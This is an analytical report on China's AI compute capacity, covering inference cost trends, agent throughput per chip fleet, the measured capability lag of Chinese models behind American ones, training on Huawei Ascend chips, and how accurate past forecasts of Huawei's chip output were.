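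In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) estimates a slower price decline, using a market-wide index built from about 21,000 posted prices. Adjusted for quality, prices per token roughly halved each year over 2025 and 2026. The cost of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. The estimated price trend is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Excluding those whose questions may have leaked into training data changed the yearly trend by a factor of about 1.6, though it hardly changed the ranking of models.

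Prices are also an imperfect measure of computation. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's gross margin on its GPT models is 50%, while the Chinese company Moonshot sells Kimi K2.6 close to cost. If so, comparing their prices makes the GPT models look twice as demanding as they are. Operators can charge more for faster answers, which use chips less efficiently. A shortage of chips could raise prices while the computation per answer falls. Relying on prices is a particular problem in a forecast about China, where chips are scarce and a government fleet may not charge its users at all.

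### The rising cost of the frontier

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model through a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The best models have become larger and reason for longer, which has outweighed the fall in the price per token. The range is rough because only five to seven models set a new record on each benchmark.

The two trends have opposite effects on a fleet that never grows. The table treats price as a measure of computation and starts both kinds of work at 100 tasks a day:

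| Tasks a fixed fleet can do each day | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed difficulty, 3 times cheaper each year | 100 | 300 | 900 |
| Frontier model, 3 times more expensive each year | 100 | 33 | 11 |
| Frontier model, 18 times more expensive each year | 100 | 6 | 0.3 |

The ninefold gain on fixed work could be from 2 to 60 times if the 90% intervals for the yearly gain apply to both years. The frontier figures are suitable only for short forecasts, because at 18 times a year the cost of running a frontier Model would rise almost two million times in five years, which nobody could afford.

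A state can also avoid most of the loss by running slightly older models. Suppose frontier models get 3 times more expensive to run each year, and each level of performance gets 3 times cheaper every year after somebody first reaches it. After two years, the fleet could still do 100 tasks a day with models that match the frontier of one year earlier. If frontier models instead get 18 times more expensive each year, the fleet would have to use models about 17 months behind the frontier. In both cases, the lag would keep increasing if the state never expanded the fleet.

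### What one consumer chip can run

Consumer hardware provides more direct evidence, because this evidence does not depend on prices. Epoch AI compared the leading models with open-weight models small enough to run on one high-end gaming chip, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. Using data up to August 2025, it found that the small models matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%. The small models had at most about 33 billion parameters, compared with 552 billion for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash.

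The delay may be longer in real use, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. It may also have changed since 2025. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that open-weight models of any size had trailed the closed frontier by four months since January 2026. A model that fits on one gaming chip can't be better than the best open-weight model, so its delay should be at least four months.

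Given these results, a shortage of advanced chips is unlikely to delay a state's use of a given capability by much more than a year, provided developers keep publishing good small models. However, a single chip can serve only a few users.

### From chips to tokens to agents

Suppose a state has a larger fleet of 1 million H100e. Epoch AI's study of world inference capacity provides the output per chip needed to estimate how much work this fleet could do. Epoch AI first calculated how fast Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems could run Kimi K2.6, which uses 32 billion parameters per token. It then fitted the calculation to 111 measured runs of the previous version, Kimi K2.5. In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, with a delay of 5 milliseconds per token.

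For requests with 25,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, Epoch AI estimated that 3.4 million of these chips could write 6 billion tokens a second. Each chip is worth about 2.5 H100e:

3.4 million × 2.5 = 8.5 million H100e

6 billion ÷ 8.5 million ≈ 700 tokens a second per H100e

The rest of the conversion needs three more assumptions:

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for inference | Half the fleet, with the rest used for training | 500,000 H100e |
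| Chips busy at any moment | 55%, ChinaTalk's figure for inference in China | 275,000 H100e |
| Tokens written per second | 700 per H100e | 190 million |
| Tokens written per day | 86,400 seconds | 17 trillion |
| Simultaneous agents | 35 tokens a second each | 5.5 million |

Epoch AI estimates that Meta employees were each generating about 1 million output tokens per day with AI in 2026. The fleet could support about 17 million people at that rate.

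The length of the input affects the result most. With 8,000 tokens of input, the fleet could run about 18 million agents, but with 128,000 it could run only 460,000. Long inputs are common in practice. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* gives a median of 88,000 tokens for the real coding sessions in its tests. But Epoch AI's calculation assumes the chips process every request from scratch, so a system that reuses stored context could run many more agents.

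A benchmark that allows this reuse provides a check. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays recorded sessions of agents fixing problems in public software, adding agents until their output becomes too slow or they wait too long for the first token. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, inputs average about 27,000 tokens, and the test pauses, typically for about one second, whenever an agent uses a software tool. Nvidia reports 57.5 agents per GB300 on DeepSeek's V4-Pro at 30 tokens a second. Epoch AI's figures imply about 50 per chip at 35 tokens a second. The two results are close partly by luck, because V4-Pro uses about 50% more parameters per token than Kimi K2.6, which offsets some of the benefit of reuse.

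The same benchmark shows how misleading H100e can be for this kind of work. The older H200 supported only 1.4 agents per chip. The 275,000 busy H100e could run about 6.3 million agents if they were GB300s, but only 385,000 if they were H200s. Artificial Analysis set up the H200 test itself, while Nvidia tuned the GB300 system, so better H200 software might reduce the gap. The H200's limited memory is harder to work around. SemiAnalysis found that H200s compete well on cost when serving few users but lack the HBM to serve V4-Pro to many.

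China's fleet contains few of Nvidia's newest chips, so 5.5 million agents per million H100e is too optimistic for models of this size. Smaller models such as V4.1-Flash would suit its chips better.

A fleet can run far fewer agents if they use the most capable models. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how much agents could work if they ran on all the chips that memory makers' shipments from 2025 to 2027 could support. It counts each agent as 4.2 full-time employees because an agent works 168 hours a week instead of 40. Agents running V4-Pro would work as many hours as 8 billion employees, while agents running today's best models would work as many as 140 to 700 million. At that ratio, a fleet that could run 5.5 million V4-Pro agents could run only about 100,000 to 500,000 agents on the most capable models.

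Demand is growing too. Epoch AI found that the number of tokens people use was rising about tenfold a year, partly because agents work through long tasks. At that rate, a fixed fleet that exactly met demand at the start and tripled its output per chip each year would meet 30% of demand after one year and 9% after two, so its owner would have to decide which uses matter most.

### Why more agents don't replace a better model

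The number of tasks a state can run at once depends on its total inference capacity, and the kinds of tasks depend on the capability of its best model. Many tasks do not need the most capable model available. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, used security fixes that had not yet reached users to break into six versions of the Firefox browser in a controlled test, at a cost of about $1,000 each. A state with a large fleet could try the same method on many programs at once. If inference became three times as efficient each year, each attempt would need a ninth of the computation after two years.

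Work that depends on a few difficult steps is different. Tadepalli points out that standard economic models of research imply that enough first-year students could outperform a leading AI researcher, which is hard to believe. In Tadepalli's own model, AI can do a share α of research tasks and people have to do the rest. Even with unlimited computing power, output relative to human researchers alone cannot exceed:

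(1 − α)^(−1 ÷ (1 − σ))

Here σ measures how easily one kind of task can replace another, and Tadepalli sets it to 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks, unlimited copies raise output at most about sixfold, and if it can do 90%, the limit is about 370-fold. But a state needs enough chips to benefit from a better model. If its AI agents can supply only as much labour as its human researchers, output can at most double, however capable the AI is. The exact limits depend on σ, which is uncertain, but Tadepalli's model gives a good reason to estimate capacity and capability separately.

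Longer reasoning makes them harder to separate, because an operator can use extra capacity to get better answers from the same model. The model can write out more reasoning steps, or make several attempts and keep the best. This can be very expensive. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run a version of its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that, among the best-value models, spending ten times as much to run a benchmark went with roughly the same improvement as 8 to 10 months of progress at constant cost. On the science questions, for example, spending ten times as much would raise a score of 70% to about 80%. This estimate compares different models, and the expensive ones are often larger as well as slower, so longer reasoning alone may improve scores less.

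A state with a fixed fleet could therefore make up some of its delay on a few important problems, but it would do only a tenth as many tasks. A state with ten times as many chips could do this for all its work. Extra attempts help most when answers are easy to check, as with a mathematical proof or a software exploit, and much less when nobody can tell which attempt is right.

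## Do compute estimates match the AI models that appear?

Analysts can check estimates of a state's compute against the models its developers release. China has far less compute than the United States, so its best models should be weaker, and most measurements from 2026 put them two to eight months behind. That lag seems small for the gap in compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that the American company Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Converting the compute gap into months removes much of this apparent mismatch, and benchmarks that favour Chinese models explain some of the rest.

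### Measuring the lag

The lag is the time between an American model reaching a given level of capability and a Chinese model doing the same. Epoch AI measures it with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with lags ranging from four to 14 months.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind. It used nine benchmarks, covering cyberattacks, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and committed to them before seeing the results. It combined the scores with a method from school testing that estimates each model's capability and each task's difficulty together:

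probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − capability))

V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. OpenAI's latest model at the time, GPT-5.5, had roughly 13 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task. The gap varied widely between benchmarks. Both models scored 96% on one mathematics competition, but on PortBench, a private test of translating programs between programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

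The next Chinese model that CAISI examined was closer to American models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the model, which Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) released in June, to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of six months earlier. In cyberattacks, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also found a four-month lag on 70 short hacking tasks. The lag was somewhat longer in simulated multi-step attacks on whole networks, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026).

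Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 attempts to exploit browser flaws, K3 never gained full control of the target program, whereas the best American models did so in about 20. Moonshot then trained K3 further and released the result as Kimi K3.1 Pro. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it matched Mythos 5, Anthropic's model from June, on three new and better-defended networks.

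*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the shortest lag, using an index that Artificial Analysis built to compare models over time. When Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, the model matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Moonshot had unveiled the model on 23 October, so China's own lag was then about 52 days. By 3 December, with no better open-weight model available, the open-weight lag had grown to 93 days.

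| Evaluator | Tasks | Chinese model | Similar American model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | Combined benchmarks | Best at each date | Best at each date | 7 (4 to 14) |
| CAISI, April 2026 | Five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5 | 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Four fields | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | 70 hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
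| UK AISI, December 2026 | Three simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | 4 to 5 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Combined benchmarks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2 at release, 3 by December |

### Is the lag growing?

These measurements show no clear growth in the lag during 2026. CAISI's estimate fell from eight months to six. UK AISI's range for open-weight models was 6–10 months for most of 2025, fell to 4–7 months in July, and had "broadly held" by December. Epoch AI's average for open-weight models rose from three months in October 2025 to four since January 2026.

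Figures for open-weight models are an imperfect guide to China, because some Chinese models are closed and some open-weight models are American. In December 2026, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months further behind than K3.1 Pro. Amazon has no shortage of chips, so a company's aims and skill also matter.

Extrapolating a short trend can give poor forecasts. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, showed that open models' lag behind closed ones on Artificial Analysis' main index had been shrinking since mid-2024 and would reach zero on 3 December 2026 if it continued in a straight line. Dborin doubted that it would, because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On that date, Raschka measured a lag of three months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of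 task that models can complete. That length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates open models would catch up in about 11 months, but this too extrapolates a short trend.

A fixed set of tests also becomes less informative over time. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark reflects the period in which it was made, so no single set can measure the gap across several years. Once the leading models score close to full marks, followers can catch up on the test while remaining behind in general.

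### Converting a compute gap into months

A large compute gap can produce a short lag because the frontier moves quickly. Suppose the leader trains its best model with R times as much compute as the follower and both use equally good methods. If compute and better algorithms together multiply the leader's effective training compute by G each year, then:

lag in years = ln R ÷ ln G

Estimates by Ho, Denain and colleagues imply that the compute used for frontier models grew about 4.5-fold a year, while algorithms improved 6-fold. G is the product of the two rates, 27, or 13.5 with the older estimate of threefold algorithmic progress.

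| Leader's training compute as a multiple of the follower's | Lag if G = 27 | Lag if G = 13.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 months | 7 months |
| 10 | 8 months | 11 months |
| 16 | 10 months | 13 months |
| 50 | 14 months | 18 months |

A ratio of 16 is realistic. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, its best model of 2025, with 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations and that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10²⁵, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. For that ratio, the formula predicts a lag of 10 to 13 months, but Epoch AI measured an average of seven. The formula would give a seven-month lag if the compute gap were only about 5 to 7 times. Something other than compute therefore has to make up for a factor of roughly 2 to 3.5, or 5 to 7 if the true lag is the four months common in 2026.

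Under this formula, a stable lag is consistent with projections in which China's share of world compute shrinks. If imports are small, that share falls from 14% to between 2.8% and 4.7% over the three years to the end of 2028. If the largest training runs grow in proportion to total compute and G is 27, the lag grows by only four to six months over that period. Growth of less than two months in 2026 would be hard to detect because the evaluators' estimates differ by more than that.

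### Following and copying

A follower can save compute by skipping some of the leader's failed experiments. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, suggests that the final training run may use a fifth or less of the compute needed to develop a model. The rest goes to testing designs and data, training smaller versions and similar work. A developer that skipped all of this other work would reduce its compute use fivefold. That is an upper limit, because every laboratory has to test its own data and designs, but even half of that saving would account for the smaller of the unexplained factors.

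Published methods further reduce the number of experiments needed, since Moonshot or Meituan can build on DeepSeek's work without repeating it. But American companies can read the same papers, so publication helps China mainly by letting many small laboratories pool their research.

A developer can also save compute by sending a large number of requests to a rival's model and training its own model on the answers. This is a cruder form of distillation than DeepSeek uses between its own models, because outsiders usually see only the text the rival's model produces and not the probability it gave to each possible word. The answers can replace expensive expert-written examples and some reinforcement learning, but not pretraining, which takes trillions of words.

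Western laboratories often accuse Chinese companies of distilling their models. The Decoder notes that, until Kimi K3 appeared, distillation was the usual explanation for how Chinese laboratories kept up with less compute. Some analysts think distillation explains less of their progress. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told the broadcaster DW that K3's success owed much to talent, infrastructure and resources. Nathan Lambert, who met members of the Kimi team in China, argues in Interconnects that Chinese companies have now shown they can do more than follow quickly.

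Test results partly support the sceptics. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that K3.1 Pro scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, higher than any American model it measured. Imitation alone would be unlikely to produce that result, although a developer could combine several rivals' outputs and improve on them with its own training. Distillation is therefore probably one cause of the short lag, but how much it contributes is unknown. If it contributes a lot, American companies could lengthen the lag by making their models harder to copy, even if China's compute stayed the same.

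### Concentrated and rented chips

A national total says little about what one company can put into one model. Moonshot has not disclosed how much text it used to train K3, so Cunningham assumes 35 trillion tokens, the amount Meituan reported for a similar model. The standard approximation is six operations per active parameter per token:

6 × 104 billion parameters × 35 trillion tokens ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations

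Cunningham's published figure is slightly higher, at 2.4 × 10²⁵. H100s working at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed would finish that run in three months if there were about 7,800 of them:

2.4 × 10²⁵ ÷ (0.99 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40) ≈ 6.1 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds ≈ 700,000 chip-days

That is 0.3% of the 2.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimates China can use. Even with five times as many chips to cover experiments, the share is under 1.5%. A single well-funded company could gather that many chips, so a large national deficit need not stop China from training a model like K3.

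There is little evidence that China concentrates its best chips in this way. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) describes the opposite problem, with domestic chips spread over dozens of developers. But Chinese laboratories may be able to use a larger share of their compute for development. Lambert points out that AI adoption started later in China, and a company with fewer customers needs fewer chips to serve them. Publishing a model's weights also lets other companies serve some of its users, a point Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution makes about Moonshot in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

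Rented chips shrink the gap further. In a comment quoted by The Decoder, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis wrote that a small, talented team with strong research helped make up for much of Moonshot's compute deficit. He also pointed out that Chinese companies can easily rent chips abroad. On ChinaTalk's figures, an estimate that leaves out rented capacity overstates the national gap by a factor of about 1.6. It may overstate the gap much more for a company that rents most of its chips.

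### Flattering benchmarks and unreleased models

Chinese models do better on the tests their developers choose. V4 Pro was roughly level with American models only two months older on DeepSeek's selection of benchmarks, but eight months behind on CAISI's, which included private tests. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it well below the earlier Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Moonshot published 35 results for Kimi K3 a week before the model's weak hacking results came out. K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 19 of the 35, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

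Artificial Analysis provided a broader comparison in October 2026, when it rebuilt its main index so that 60% of it used private questions or answers. The best American model's lead over K3.1 Pro grew from 3 points to 12. On a new set of scientific research tasks, K3.1 Pro scored 34% and the leading American model scored 63%. Private questions are harder to train for, deliberately or by accident, but the new index also included harder tasks, so the larger gap does not measure cheating.

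American companies also select favourable results, and a poor result on one private test may only show that a model is bad at that kind of work. But the independent tests are consistent enough to make a lag of four to eight months more credible than the two months in developers' own comparisons. At eight months, the formula implies a compute gap of 6 to 9 times, which leaves less to be explained by distillation and other savings in compute.

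Unreleased models make every published lag uncertain. Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and UK AISI notes that Mythos 5 is not Anthropic's most capable model. If an American company finishes a model three months before releasing it and a Chinese company releases its own at once, a measured lag of four months is really seven. Chinese companies also delay releases, so the measured lag is off only by the difference between the two delays.

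### Training on Chinese chips

Few Chinese developers have trained leading models on Chinese chips. Blablová and Rahman found that developers had used Western hardware to train more than 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024. The first model reportedly trained entirely on domestic chips, iFLYTEK's Spark 3.5, came out in January 2024. Huawei's published training runs used only several thousand chips.

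In August 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed people, reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its planned R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. It could not complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers in its office, and went back to Nvidia chips for training. This is the best-known failure to train a model on Ascend chips, but DeepSeek has not documented it, and earlier rumours on social media had claimed that the training succeeded. The newspaper's account fits the software problems that other developers describe, but outsiders cannot tell from it whether the chips, the software or DeepSeek's inexperience with them was to blame.

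DeepSeek's V4 is a less clear case. The company said it had optimised the model for Ascend, and Reuters reported that some of the training ran on Ascend chips. Cunningham points out that "training" could mean the enormous pretraining run or the later stages, in which the model mostly generates and scores answers. The later stages resemble inference, which Ascend chips do well.

The Chinese delivery company Meituan has made the strongest claim. It says that it trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 domestic chips without once having to go back to an earlier saved version. Cunningham checked whether this was possible. The model uses about 48 billion parameters per token, so training it on 35 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁵ operations. Meituan said its chips had less memory than an H800, which rules out the Ascend 910C and points to the older 910B or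 something similar. Suppose such chips reach 30% of their rated speed, as Huawei reported for one of its own runs, and make progress 60% of the time:

10²⁵ ÷ (3.76 × 10¹⁴ × 0.30 × 0.60) ≈ 1.7 million chip-days

Fifty thousand chips would need about 34 days for the run, so the claim is plausible. But Meituan has not published the duration, utilisation or failure rate, and nobody outside the company has verified the run. Independent tests rank LongCat 2.0 with small American models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the frontier.

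In July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. The figures come from a leaked transcript of the meeting that spread online. Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek paused its next fundraising round and that Liang was frustrated by the leak. Bloomberg's report suggests that the meeting was real, but does not confirm every line of the transcript.

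Cunningham finds the four-to-one ratio reasonable for inference but too generous for training. He estimates that a GB300 has about five times the rated speed of an Ascend 950DT but does eight to ten times as much training work. An H100e of Ascend chips would therefore do only half to two-thirds as much training as an H100e of Nvidia chips. In inference, however, Ascends performed better than their rating in DeepSeek's live service. At these rates, 16,000 Ascend 950DTs would take about five months to train a model of K3's size. A cluster of 50,000 would take about seven weeks, or up to 146 days if utilisation were poor and failures frequent.

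Cunningham concludes that 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950-class chips, available for most of a year, could support the development of a model like K3. Huawei is likely to make that many 950DTs in 2026 if it continues to get enough memory. DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to keep Nvidia chips for their most important runs, so forecasters should treat domestic chips as usable for training but count only part of their computing power.

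### Inferring compute from a released model

A developer that releases a model must have had at least enough compute to train it. If the developer publishes the number of active parameters and training tokens, anyone can estimate that minimum. The model doesn't set a maximum on the compute available, since the final training run may have used only a small part of the developer's chips and a tiny part of the country's.

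Benchmark scores are a much worse guide to training compute. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 3, released in February 2025, with 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the same month, used about a tenth as many operations and scored 3 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. DeepSeek's R1, released a month earlier, used about a ninetieth as many and still scored slightly higher than Grok 3. R1 and Claude were trained to reason at length before answering, which explains part of the difference. An analyst who inferred compute from scores alone would have ranked the three developers wrongly.

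Public tests cover only models that evaluators can obtain, so they cannot show what a military or intelligence agency has trained in secret. The best downloadable model, K3.1 Pro, sets a minimum for what such an agency could use, because any agency with enough suitable chips can run it. Chip counts could not rule out a secret model of K3's size either, because training one in three months would take only 7,800 H100s, far fewer than the 3 million H100e between the low and high ends of ChinaTalk's estimate (1.8 to 4.8 million).

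A secret run on the scale of Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, would be harder to hide. It would take about 160,000 H100s, twice the estimated capacity of Huawei's Horinger campus, running for three months. If the chips were all on one site, satellite analysts would have a good chance of finding the building, but they could not tell what the chips were doing. A government might also use a company's unreleased model instead of building anything, which would leave no sign in chip counts or satellite images.

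## How accurate have past forecasts been?

Few public forecasts of China's compute are old enough to check, and those that are include both underestimates and overestimates. Most forecasts of Huawei's 2025 output were too low, one by a factor of four. Forecasts that Chinese chips would keep catching up in speed, or that China would keep its share of world compute, now look too high. Some of these errors come from comparing figures that count different things. American forecasts of Soviet missile numbers, which cover a longer period, were first far too high and then too low.

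### Huawei's output in 2025

The best-known forecast came from the Commerce Department's Jeffrey Kessler, at a House subcommittee hearing on 12 June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had recently given a figure of 200,000 chips. A congressman asked whether this was the government's formal estimate and whether it covered Huawei or all Chinese AI chips (Zafar, *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*). Kessler said that Huawei's Ascend "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000" (*Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*). He expected most, if not all, of the chips to go to Chinese companies.

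Huawei shipped about 800,000 AI chips that year. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026) reports that IDC counted about 812,000. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis had predicted 805,000, including 653,000 of the newer 910Cs, and Epoch AI later estimated 800,000. All three figures are outside estimates, and Epoch AI's is not independent of the SemiAnalysis forecast because it relies partly on SemiAnalysis for its Huawei data. But IDC's count would also have to be badly wrong for the forecast of 200,000 to be close.

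| Forecast of 2025 output | Made in | Chips | Share of IDC's 812,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mizuho Securities | May 2025 | 700,000 | 86% |
| Commerce Department | June 2025 | 200,000 or fewer | At most 25% |
| Huawei's reported target | July 2025 | 400,000 | 49% |
| SemiAnalysis | September 2025 | 805,000 | 99% |
| McGuire, median case | December 2025 | 400,000 | 49% |
| McGuire, aggressive case | December 2025 | 800,000 | 99% |

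Mizuho's forecast is arguably more impressive than SemiAnalysis's, which was published when two-thirds of the year was over. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) reports that SMIC was mass-producing the 910C, with a yield that Mizuho put at about 30%. The research firm TechInsights later took apart several 910Cs and found logic dies from TSMC and parts from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). A forecast based on SMIC's yields could therefore come close to the right total while missing an important source of the chips.

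Several of the low forecasts started from a low count for the previous year. MERICS's *Despite Huawei’s progress, Nvidia continues to dominate AI chips market in China* says that Huawei sold 200,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2024 and planned to make 400,000 chips of both kinds in 2025. Blablová and Rahman reported the same two numbers. Patel and colleagues put Huawei's 2024 shipments at 507,000. If they are right, output grew by about 60% in 2025, although Huawei's reported plan implied that it would double. The planned total was still only about half the actual one because the starting count was so low.

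Reports from inside the industry were not much more accurate. Asia Business Daily's *Huawei to Double Advanced AI Chip Production Next Year* cites a September 2025 Bloomberg report, based on anonymous sources, that Huawei would make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, double its 2025 output. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, less than half the SemiAnalysis figure for the same chip.

In December, with 2025 nearly over, McGuire called 800,000 chips a "very aggressive" assumption for Huawei's output that year, and wrote that SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to finish only 200,000 to 300,000. But in their September study for SemiAnalysis, Patel and colleagues predicted 805,000 for 2025 and estimated that Chinese HBM could support 250,000 to 300,000 in 2026, so McGuire may have applied the 2026 figure to 2025. His main conclusion holds either way, because even in his aggressive case Huawei would have made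 only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025.

### What the 200,000 counted

Kessler spoke of Huawei's capacity, but other people repeated the number as something broader. The Wire China describes Lutnick's figure as the number of advanced chips that China could make, and McGuire describes the department's figure as the number that China would make. The verdict on the forecast depends on the definition:

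| Possible meaning of the 200,000 | Estimate for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finished Huawei chips, whatever the origin of their parts | About 800,000 | Four times too low |
| AI chips from all Chinese designers | 1.65 million | Eight times too low |
| Huawei chips that SMIC's logic dies could support | From very few to more than 1 million | Unresolved |
| Huawei chips with Chinese logic dies and Chinese HBM | Very few | Too high |

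IDC's count of 1.65 million includes many weak chips that Lutnick would probably not have called advanced. The bottom row tests a suggestion by You and colleagues that the department counted only chips made entirely within China's supply chain. That would not make the department's figure right, because CXMT had shipped very little HBM by then.

The remaining possibility is that the department counted only chips with logic dies from SMIC. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, though there was too little memory to finish them all. McGuire thinks it possible that TSMC made nearly all the dies in Huawei's chips and SMIC few or none. TSMC's dies could have been enough. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million of them through a breach of export controls. A 910B contains one die and a 910C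 two, so if nearly all the 2024 chips were 910Bs, Huawei needed:

507,000 + (653,000 × 2) + 152,000 ≈ 2.0 million dies in finished chips

2.0 million ÷ 0.75 ≈ 2.6 million dies, including failed packages

Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* reports that the 75% packaging yield came from industry sources who spoke to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The calculation shows only that TSMC could have supplied both years' chips if most of its dies worked, not that SMIC's dies went unused.

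The figure of 200,000 was therefore wrong by a factor of four as a forecast of how many chips Huawei's customers would receive. Members of Congress had good reason to understand it that way, because Kessler went on to say where the chips would be delivered. It might have been about right as an estimate of what SMIC could support, but outsiders would need to know how many of the dies SMIC made to check this.

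Six months later, American officials were using a much higher number. The House Select Committee on China (2025) cites a press report that officials deciding whether to allow H200 sales considered estimates that Huawei would be able to make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes only 430,000. The earlier, lower figure had supported the case that export controls were working, while the higher one supported relaxing them. This is a reason to ask how each agency reached its estimate, though it doesn't prove that anyone chose the numbers to fit the policy.

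### A performance gap that stopped closing

In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman wrote that Chinese hardware was "closing the gap" with Western hardware. They compared Huawei's 910C with Nvidia's B200 and found that the American chip was three times as fast, down from about ten times in 2018. A year later, Epoch AI put the gap between Nvidia's B300 and Huawei's Ascend 950 at 6.75 times. The two comparisons use different chips and different number formats, and changing one thing at a time shows how much each contributes:

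| Comparison | Nvidia's speed as a multiple of Huawei's |
|---|---|
| B200 and 910C, 16-bit operations | 3.0 |
| B300 instead of the B200 | 3.3 |
| Ascend 950 instead of the 910C, both rated in H100e | 5.0 |
| 4-bit operations instead of 8-bit | 6.75 |

The third row uses H100e because the 910C does not natively support FP8, the 8-bit number format used to rate the other chips. Epoch AI rates the 910C by its 16-bit speed relative to the H100's, which gives 0.76 H100e, compared with 0.51 for the Ascend 950.

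The rise from 3 to 5 reflects a real change in the hardware, mostly Huawei's decision to make a smaller chip. The rest of the increase, beyond 5, comes from the number format and makes up a little over a third of the total on a logarithmic scale. Moving from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic doubles the Ascend 950's speed but multiplies the B300's by 2.7. This further increase matters for running models that calculate with 4-bit numbers, but for training in 8-bit arithmetic, a gap of 5 is the better figure.

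The trend was also weaker in 2025 than it appeared. Blablová and Rahman's own table of chips gives these 16-bit speeds, in trillions of operations a second:

| Year | Leading Western chip | Huawei's best chip | Western speed as a multiple of Huawei's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Nvidia V100: 125 | 910A: 256 | 0.5 |
| 2020 | Nvidia A100: 312 | 910A: 256 | 1.2 |
| 2022 | Nvidia H100: 989 | 910B: 376 | 2.6 |
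| 2023 | AMD MI300X: 1,307 | 910B: 376 | 3.5 |
| 2024 | Nvidia B200: 2,250 | 910C: 752 | 3.0 |
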